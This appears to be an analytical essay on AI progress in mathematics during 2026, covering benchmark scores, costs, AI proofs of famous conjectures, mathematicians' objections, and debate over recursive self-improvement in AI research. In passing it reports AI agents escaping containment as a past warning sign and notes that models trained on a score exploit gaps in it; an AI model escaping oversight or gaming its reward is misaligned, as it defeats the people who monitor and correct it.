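Respondents to one public survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd forecast only 32% for a full year later, and he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. The survey probably attracted people who followed AI closely, and they had to look only a year ahead. But they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

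### Forecasts that ran too high

Hassabis was early by only about two months, but he was wrong about who would solve the problem. In Manifold's market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, which was specifically about his company's team, traders put the chance at 22%, and a later copy of the page shows 13%. Traders seem to have been right to judge whether AI could solve the problem separately from which company would.

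Bold predictions did worse outside mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by early September, and the only hit was IMO gold by 2025. The four misses were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most publicized claims, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Still, three of the misses were about 2025, when most people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

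According to Todd's review, events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. The scenario was somewhat too fast, but still more accurate than nearly all the cautious forecasts.

### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

Benchmark scores are the most common way to measure how fast AI is improving, and FrontierMath has the longest useful record for hard mathematics. The last column converts each score into odds.

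| Date | System | Score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | 2% | 1 to 49 |
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased version | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 1 to 3 |
| End of 2025 | Best result | 40.7% | 1 to 1.5 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Tier 4 only | 88% | 7 to 1 |
| September 2026 | Best result | 94% | 16 to 1 |

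Percentages make progress look slow near 0% and near 100% and fast in between, a distortion that odds avoid. The odds grew about 34-fold from November 2024 to the end of 2025, or 31% a month, and another 23-fold over the next nine months, or 42% a month. On these figures, progress sped up a little in 2026.

But the test changed too, when Epoch AI corrected the errors it had found in 42% of the problems. If every one of these errors had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version, and a score of 40.7% would have meant solving 70% of the sound problems. With that adjustment, the odds grew by about 38% a month before the end of 2025 and 24% a month afterwards, which would mean progress slowed. The truth is probably between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, so the series can't show whether progress sped up in 2026.

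It can't show much about future progress either, because a model at 94% has only six points left to gain, and some of those may be for problems with errors that the audit missed. Epoch AI had expected Tier 4 to remain too hard for models for years, but scores there are close to the same limit.

Unsolved problems are the obvious replacement. Epoch AI discusses its set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in an interview with Litt called *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. No model can get the top score on it just by matching what people already know. But each problem is a reliable test only once, because after a model solves it, the solution may end up in the next model's training data.

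### The age of the problems

News reports often give a problem's age to show how hard it was. AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026 and an 87-year-old one in July. In September it settled a question about 90 years old, and in November it proved a conjecture from 1859. A chart of these ages would show sharp acceleration.

Ranking problems by age would also put the Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved by a counterexample that fits on three lines, far above the Unique Games Conjecture, which was only 24 years old and needed a general proof. A problem's age doesn't measure how many people tried to solve it, how hard they tried, or whether they were all trying to prove something false. Many of the Erdős problems were decades old, but hardly anyone had worked on them.

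The age of a famous problem is somewhat more informative, because we know good mathematicians attempted it. But it measures difficulty for people, which may be quite different from difficulty for a model.

### Success rates and costs

A success rate on a fixed list of problems would be a much better measure of the pace. The published rates for open problems rose from 0.6% to 5.9% during 2026, but they come from different lists and from attempts that used different amounts of computation. A proper test would give successive models the same problems and the same compute budget, without access to one another's solutions. OpenAI has the best data and could run its older models on the 4,000 problems behind its October release.

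Cost per result remains a useful measure after models reach the maximum score on a benchmark. If two models both score 100%, the cheaper one is still an improvement.

| Run | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| o1-pro, 2025 US olympiad | $228 for 1.2 points out of 42 | The model's runs on the contest |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 IMO | $3.23 for 42 points | Best solutions only, other attempts left out |
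| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems, May 2026 | A few hundred dollars per problem | Perhaps $12,000 per solution with failures included |
| OpenAI, ten results, August 2026 | About $200 per result | Successful searches, at a public model's prices |
| Claude, zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | 31 million output tokens, or about $1,550 at GPT-6 Astra's price | Two sessions, without the expert checks |
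| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Several million dollars, or at least $10 million | Two estimates of the computing cost |
| OpenAI, typical October result | $100 to $1,000 | Outsiders' estimate; $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution with failures included |

Bubeck gave the lower Navier–Stokes estimate, and Daily Baltic reports the higher one, which includes electricity. Because estimates for even this much-discussed run differ so much, small differences between other rows are not meaningful.

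The rows also measure different things. Some use the price a customer would pay, which includes profit and may have little to do with the cost of running an unreleased model. Several leave out failures. None includes the cost of training the model or paying the mathematicians who chose the problems or checked the proofs. The September and October rows are not directly comparable, because one is for a single very hard problem and the other is an average over problems that one agent could solve, so they don't show that mathematics became thousands of times cheaper between those months.

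The olympiad rows come closest to a fair comparison, since the two contests have the same format. In spring 2025, $228 bought almost no points. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents. The graders were different, and Cline's price leaves out some attempts, but even if the true price was ten times higher, the cost of olympiad-level work had fallen sharply.

### A jump in 2026, or steady growth?

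In July 2025 no AI could solve the hardest IMO problem. Ten months later one had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, and by the end of 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This could mean that the models suddenly became much better in 2026, or that they improved steadily until they could begin solving open problems.

The best argument for a jump is based on how long tasks take people. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate drops below some level, such as 50% or 80%. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Alex Wei roughly estimates that a research result takes a person 1,000 times as long as an IMO problem, which is about ten doublings. AI went from IMO problems to a research result in ten months, but ten doublings would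 take almost six years at seven months each, and more than three years even at four months each.

In its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI also described a "step change in performance" for its new internal model, but it published no benchmark scores for that model. OpenAI had a reason to make the model sound exceptional, though the proof suggests that the model was very good.

I don't think the horizon argument works, because solving open problems doesn't require a model to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. With an exact checker, one success in a hundred attempts is enough, and a model can sometimes complete tasks far longer than those it completes reliably. A company can also try thousands of problems and announce the ones its model solved.

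Under these conditions, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model solves 0.3% of the problems on a list of 4,000, and its odds of solving a problem improve by 30% a month, roughly the rate for FrontierMath before 2026. It solves 12 problems at first. A year later it solves 6.5% of them, or about 260. The odds improved at the same monthly rate throughout, but the results would go from a few curiosities in the first year to many new theorems in the second. If the company had tried only 100 problems in the first year, it would probably have solved none.

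The order of events fits this picture fairly well, since minor Erdős problems were solved first and famous conjectures later. Several models from two companies were involved, and in August Alpöge used Fable, which was already on sale, to solve five of the ten problems that OpenAI had just announced. Part of what looked like new ability had therefore existed before anyone used it.

METR's horizons also rose without an obvious break. Most LEAP forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it did so in April and that his own forecast of six hours by December seemed on track. Going from three hours to six in those eight months would be one doubling, which is close to the long-run trend. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so these results can't rule out a jump specific to mathematics.

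If the pace changed, it more likely did so in 2024. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen nearly twice as fast since about April of that year as it did before. Companies began training models to reason around the same time. The 2026 results seem to come mainly from that faster trend, combined with far more attempts. The September model may have been a further jump, and OpenAI could settle this by publishing the model's scores alongside those of earlier models on the same problems.

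### What a plateau would have looked like

The FrontierMath scores of released models rose throughout the period from December 2024 to September 2025. The best announced score appeared to plateau over that time because the December score came from the unreleased version of o3.

If progress had really plateaued, tests run under constant conditions would have shown it. New models would have kept scoring around 40% on FrontierMath through 2026, apart from a single rise when Epoch AI corrected the errors. The 80% time horizon would have stayed below three hours. Each new model would have solved mostly the same open problems as the last, and solving more would have required spending more. Prices might still have fallen, because companies can make a model cheaper without making it better.

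None of this happened in 2026, but a plateau will now be harder to recognize, because FrontierMath and IMO scores will be flat whether or not the models improve. A slowdown would show only on problems that the best models still usually fail. Counting announcements won't be enough to detect one, since a company can produce more theorems by trying more problems.

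## What mathematicians say the proofs leave undone

Success rates, costs and benchmark scores are based on solved problems, but many mathematicians think solving problems is only part of their work. If so, the 2026 results may make AI look more capable at mathematics than it is. Some of their objections are about value. They say mathematics exists to help people understand, and a proof nobody can follow doesn't do that. Other objections are about ability, such as whether a model can invent a useful definition. Only a limit on ability would make AI progress level off, since a model can keep getting better at work that people no longer value.

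### Does a proof need a reader?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and a reader could, in principle, check the proof without trusting anyone. On this view, a long text that only a machine has checked is not a proof.

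It is hard to say which texts count as proofs. De Toffoli and Duede accept that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians in practice trust one another about fields they don't know. Hardly anyone has read the whole classification of the finite simple groups, yet mathematicians call it a proof. A text can also become readable later. Reading the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, but the version released five days later would take less than a month. Reading every line is only a first step toward seeing why the theorem is true.

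Their definition doesn't change the evidence about AI either, because the Lean code, whatever one calls it, settled a question that people had failed to answer for 167 years.

### Definitions before theorems

David Bessis is a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from a remark by the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

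Bessis illustrates this with what he considers his second-best theorem. Its proof takes only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to solve a well-known problem about reflection groups, which permanently raised his standing. He thinks the definitions were the better work, and complains that in his profession "definitions are worth zero points".

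*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a much older example. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that equations of degree five or higher have no general formula like the one for quadratics. Évariste Galois then developed a theory that uses the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain whether it can be solved with that kind of formula. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

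Until recently, a proof of a famous conjecture was reasonable evidence that someone had found new ideas. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs.

Bessis's argument is about ability as well as value. If finding the right definitions is the hard part, a model that only proves theorems may be doing the easy part. But he acknowledges that research isn't always like his example. Mathematicians have long tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, without success.

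### Math 2.0

Terence Tao criticizes the "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI". In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he proposes using AI to support the mathematical community and the role of human understanding in applying mathematics. At Harvard on November 16, four days before Alpöge released his proof, Tao said that people had lived for millennia with a scarcity of proofs. He said AI was becoming very good at the part of mathematics that can be checked objectively, but that its method "does not produce human understanding" (FAS Current, *In a dark moment for mathematics*).

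Tao was still optimistic. He compared current mathematical research to medicine based only on case studies, because a mathematician can try a method on just a few problems. With AI, mathematicians could try a method on a thousand problems and see how often it works, which would otherwise take "a thousand grad students".

The computer scientist Amit Sahai shares Tao's concern for understanding but thinks more highly of the models. In a guest post on Tao's blog, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), he writes that the AI systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas". He therefore wants more mathematicians, and wants whole research groups to spend a term or a year on one set of AI-generated ideas.

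Sahai imagines an AI designing a huge fusion power plant based on unfamiliar principles. A theorem might guarantee that the design is safe, but only within a mathematical model of the plant. Somebody would still have to judge whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai calls leaving that judgment to AI a serious position, but people would then be making enormous decisions for reasons that no human community understood. His case for human understanding would become stronger if AI kept improving.

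### How mathematics could stall

In August, Daniel Litt spoke at a meeting of mathematicians in OpenAI's offices, where the participants assumed that AI would become reliably superhuman at mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck had asked him to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid. In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), Litt imagines how mathematical progress could stall even with such AI. He stresses that this is "not a prediction" and that he expects mathematicians to adapt.

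The story begins with trends he already saw in 2026. The number of papers was rising fast, while people were asking and answering fewer questions on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians help one another. AI users were also duplicating work. Three groups proved the same conjecture in probability theory at almost the same time, with very similar arguments.

In Litt's scenario for 2027, the best career strategy is to run models on conjectures as if playing a slot machine and publish whatever comes out. Hardly anyone reads the papers, often not even their authors. Mathematicians stop discussing unfinished work because someone else's model could complete it from a few key ideas. (Several colleagues had already told Litt they were unwilling to discuss theirs.) By 2029 the models also build theories and pose conjectures, but it is unclear who engages with the results or how the next generation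 learns.

In Litt's scenario, AI can do everything mathematicians do, and human mathematics suffers because of the way universities reward people. Litt even doubts the common claim that people will always have to check formal definitions, since he sees no reason why models couldn't do it. His scenario therefore can't support a forecast that AI will plateau.

### Moving the goalposts

An obvious objection is that mathematicians valued theorems highly until machines could prove them. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton University, accepts that the standards for valuing theorems are changing and thinks they should. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, he compares proofs to gold. He argues that if someone discovered how to make gold cheaply, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price.

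Braverman argues that deciding which questions matter is part of a mathematician's job, and that AI can help explore questions but can't decide what matters to people. His argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at proposing questions, so it is hard to refute with a new AI result, but it also gives no reason to expect AI progress to slow.

### What experts did with the quasi-Riemann proof

The complaint that AI proofs don't produce understanding is partly a factual claim, and October's quasi-Riemann proof is the best evidence against it. Quanta Magazine reported within two weeks that, unlike other recent AI proofs, "this one has been unpacked by human experts". The experts had an advantage because two of them, Dunn and Radziwiłł, had pioneered some of the proof's techniques.

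*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Sang, 2026) strengthened the quasi-Riemann result within days. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) deals with larger number systems and cites a related report from Axiom Math with Lean code. The November proof of the full hypothesis superseded the improvements for the zeta function, but it doesn't cover all these larger families of L-functions.

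The follow-up papers are imperfect evidence of human understanding, however, because their authors could use AI too. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) discloses that its author had the idea of working with the number system of the Gaussian integers, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. The argument rules out zeros only above 599/600, a much weaker limit than 7/8, but a second proof can still help people see why a theorem is true.

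People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumed the 7/8 limit and derived a new bound on a number related to the Riemann hypothesis. The author acknowledged not having examined OpenAI's proof or its Lean version.

### Can AI explain its own proofs?

Many of the October papers were hard to read. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "unreadable" and says a journal would probably reject them without review. The difficulty may come partly from how models construct proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs tended to build long chains from basic tools where a person would cite a more advanced result already available. The AI and human proofs were more likely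 to differ when the proposition needed a more complex proof.

But AI can also help readers. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says he has used it to understand mathematical ideas better, which he considers the purpose of research. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) lists at least four sets of notes, outlines or explanations of the Riemann proof that were available by the end of November.

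One of the earliest guides, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. First, the proof uses the theory of theta lifts and related tools to get an upper bound on certain sums over primes that holds throughout infinitely many long ranges. Second, any zero to the right of the critical line would eventually break that bound. Third, symmetry rules out zeros to the left of the line. The guide describes the last two steps as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, and a reader can know which tools it uses without understanding why they work.

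Tao also told his Harvard audience that "AI still cannot write a good textbook". Less than two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale University. This eight-chapter introduction explains the zeta function clearly with pictures that readers can manipulate. It doesn't refute Tao, because it mostly covers material that people have explained many times.

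### Have AI systems posed good conjectures?

In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that algorithms had sometimes formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes such a system for algebraic combinatorics. A language model designs experiments, trains small neural networks on narrow tasks, studies what they have learned, and looks for counterexamples to the patterns it finds. The system posed and proved conjectures related to four problems and settled two conjectures that people had posed.

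Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, asked whether AI-generated conjectures were worth pursuing. They gave 30 papers to two agents, both using Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each for one new conjecture per paper. One agent could use any method. The other had to record how each theorem it read changed the assumptions, conclusion or setting of an earlier one.

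One of the papers is about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. A player takes any number from one pile, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The positions (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7) are lost for the player about to move. The paper proves that if someone arbitrarily relabels finitely many positions as won or lost, the lost positions far from the start still follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number.

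Both agents tested whether this holds for a wider family of games and found that whole-number shifts failed. The unguided agent went back to the original game and proposed a refinement. The agent that compared theorems followed the references to a 2009 paper that used fractional shifts. It then worked out a formula for the shifts and conjectured that the pattern holds for every game in the family.

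A mathematician who had written 12 of the 30 papers compared the agents' conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the theorem-comparing agent's conjecture for eight of the 12. AI judges also tended to find that agent's conjectures more significant, though less plausible. The experiment suggests one prompting method may be better than another, but it included no human conjectures for comparison. Nobody had proved any of the new conjectures, and some of those the agents generated were false or already known. The Nim conjecture is a sensible and useful generalization of existing theorems, but it is far from a new theory.

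### Definitions and the choice of problems

There is less evidence about definitions. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, GPT models attempted 200 randomly chosen conjectures and proposed 55 proofs, 47 of which introduced no new definitions. That count is hard to interpret without a similar one for human proofs, since most proofs of a single statement don't need new definitions. Another copy of the same GPT model judged how original the counterexamples that passed review were. It rated those from the first two rounds as standard examples or routine variations on them. In the third round, a stronger model tried the problems still unsolved, and five of six counterexamples were rated as less obvious modifications. This suggests that models, like people, try familiar tools first.

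The models weren't very good at choosing problems they could solve. Before the attempts, GPT-5.4 scored each conjecture for how likely it was to be solved soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that were later proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project on infinite-dimensional spaces, people chose the harder problems and models did the whole search for proofs. According to OpenAI (2026), Tao said in March that choosing the right problem would become the scarce skill. In August, however, Claude chose its own question when it turned from the Riemann hypothesis to the share of zeros on the critical line.

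None of the results so far includes an AI-built theory that mathematicians are known to have adopted the way they adopted Galois's. This is the best evidence for a limit on AI's ability, but it is weak because a conjecture or definition proves fruitful only when other people use it. That can take years, and the strongest models are only months old.

Later results have also undercut earlier claims about what AI couldn't do. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* said that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, argued more carefully that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would have produced many more results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released hundreds of results. On October 31, Tao quoted a British academy's view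 that people would remain essential for "providing key ideas". Three weeks later, Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea in the Riemann proof.

One good reason to think theory-building might be different is that a program can check a proof but not whether a definition is fruitful, so it is harder to reward a model for inventing one. But prose proofs presented a similar difficulty in spring 2025, when models graded one another's work far too generously, and by July two companies had models that wrote proofs at gold-medal level. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July 2026 that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. The evidence on conjectures already points that way, but there is hardly any yet on definitions.

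## Whether the pace carries over to AI research and other work

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so fast progress in mathematics might not spread to other fields. The main dispute is whether it will spread to AI research. If AI can speed up the development of better AI, progress may also speed up in other fields, even those whose results are hard to check.

### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains a change of mind. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument has four premises:

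1. AI improves very quickly at well-defined problems with reliable checks.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. Once AI can do AI research, it will fit many years of progress into one.
4. That progress will be general, so AI will also get better at work that is hard to check.

The evidence for the first premise is AI's record in mathematics. Patel concedes that AI has been better at tasks such as finding counterexamples than at building theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, so lacking them may not hold it back much.

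He thinks their absence matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, while an AI company mostly wants a training method that works. A standard test measures how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1/4 gives 1.39. The average penalty is called the loss. If two methods use the same amount of computation, the one with the lower loss is better by this measure, even if no theory explains the difference.

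Patel also argues that AI research rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, strengths that AI showed in its mathematical results. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already seen the value of its main mechanism, attention, which passes information between distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

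Patel bases the fourth premise on how widely earlier inventions spread. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he points out that researchers built the transformer for translation and then found that it could also generate images, and that they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. He accepts that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve Millennium problems but can't edit his videos, but he says it does basically everything better than GPT-3. He expects one year of automated research to produce as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

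Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because a model trained to raise a score will exploit any gap between the score and the real goal. Patel answered that researchers could use many different measures, since a trick that raises one score is unlikely to raise them all. Patel's examples were how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

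Wu also doubted that AI could produce the necessary training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu's doubt well for pretraining, but less convincingly for reinforcement learning in a field such as law, where someone still has to decide which answers deserve a reward.

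### Warning signs named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion from the Riemann hypothesis. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that for three decades people had called it the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. When AI solved earlier problems, one could reasonably ask whether those problems happened to be easy for machines. That doubt is weaker for a problem chosen beforehand, and *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) shows that Yudkowsky himself had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance.

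He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce material that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI.

Choosing the problem in advance protects against cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the methods will work elsewhere. Yudkowsky needs Patel's second premise, that AI research is testable enough, to support that conclusion.

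Scott Aaronson had made a different argument in September, after the Navier–Stokes result. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that 20 years earlier, sceptics like him said that before any AI takeover there would be clear warnings, such as agents escaping containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems". Those things have now happened. Aaronson objects to people who choose a new warning sign each time one appears, and describes his view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for late 2026.

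This is a fair challenge to anyone who once named such a sign and now dismisses it, but it is weaker evidence about the pace in other fields. A sceptic in 2006 probably assumed that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could also do most other intellectual work, and that assumption turned out to be wrong. Aaronson partly allows for this, since he thinks the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

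### Why mathematics may be a special case

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) discusses Yudkowsky's question about the canary. Williams notes that the Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, yet mathematicians could certify it within a day. Nobody could check a cancer treatment or an economic policy that quickly.

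Mathematics also suits AI because it needs no laboratory and most of what a solver needs to know is already in writing. Failed attempts use few resources and harm no one. OpenAI's October release was a major success even though the model had failed on most of the problems it tried. A doctor can't try thousands of treatments and report only the few hundred that worked, because failed treatments can harm patients.

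Physics shows why it matters whether results can be checked quickly. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the ten days in November that included the Riemann proof also brought a candidate framework for quantum gravity and a proposed definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. A computer can check the calculations, but finding out whether a theory of gravity describes nature takes experiments, which may be slow or impossible with current equipment. New concepts can take even longer to judge. One topic in Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson was that verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

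AI research has some of mathematics' advantages. Its results can be measured, and most of its knowledge is written down, although companies keep their best methods secret. But testing an idea takes far more computation than checking a proof in Lean. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

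Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, therefore disagrees mainly with the third premise. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil calls the disputed idea a "software-only singularity". With a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, better AI would find ways to use both more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, over many rounds. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

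Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, also accepts that AI will speed up research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks researchers will be short of good ideas once engineering is easy.

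Both sides therefore expect AI research to speed up, but they disagree about how much, for how long, and whether the speedup will extend to work unlike mathematics.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the third premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free tokens.

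On the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

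The 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. One possible explanation for the drop is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's judgment deserves some weight because METR saw the data, but a reader who distrusts that judgment has only the benchmark index and a wide range of estimates.

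Even so, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that a single jump, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the scores of public models alone. The acceleration is clearer when the company's unreleased models are included.

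Patel cites two other company figures, which are less useful because they show that researchers rely much more on AI but don't measure how much faster the models improved as a result. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day in early summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

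METR's assessment supports the third premise but hardly tests the fourth, because the index covers well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". In November, AI was helping researchers a great deal but not replacing them.

### How much research it takes to double progress

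*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up the researchers to produce a doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose each source used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to two units per year while compute still contributes half a unit, methods have to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If methods had originally contributed two thirds of the progress, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

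Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, so the current figure may be nearer ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, which is more useful than having ten times as many staff.

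Cotra takes this as a sign of how powerful AI assistance already is, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same model shows why the acceleration might fade. In the example with equal contributions, doubling progress the first time took nine times the original labour. Doubling it again, to four units, requires methods to contribute three and a half units instead of the original half. That is seven times the original rate, which takes 49 times the original labour, even before counting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

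AI might supply that labour, because a company can run many more copies of a better model. Erdil's estimate depends mainly on whether the company can also find enough computing power to test their ideas. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redacted analysis is probably the most important gap in the public evidence.

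### Physics, cryptography and alignment research

Several results from outside pure mathematics support the first premise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several answers that first looked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Fifty problems are enough to show that the model is very reliable at this kind of work. But each problem was well defined and had a definite answer, so the test does not show that AI can choose a good theory.

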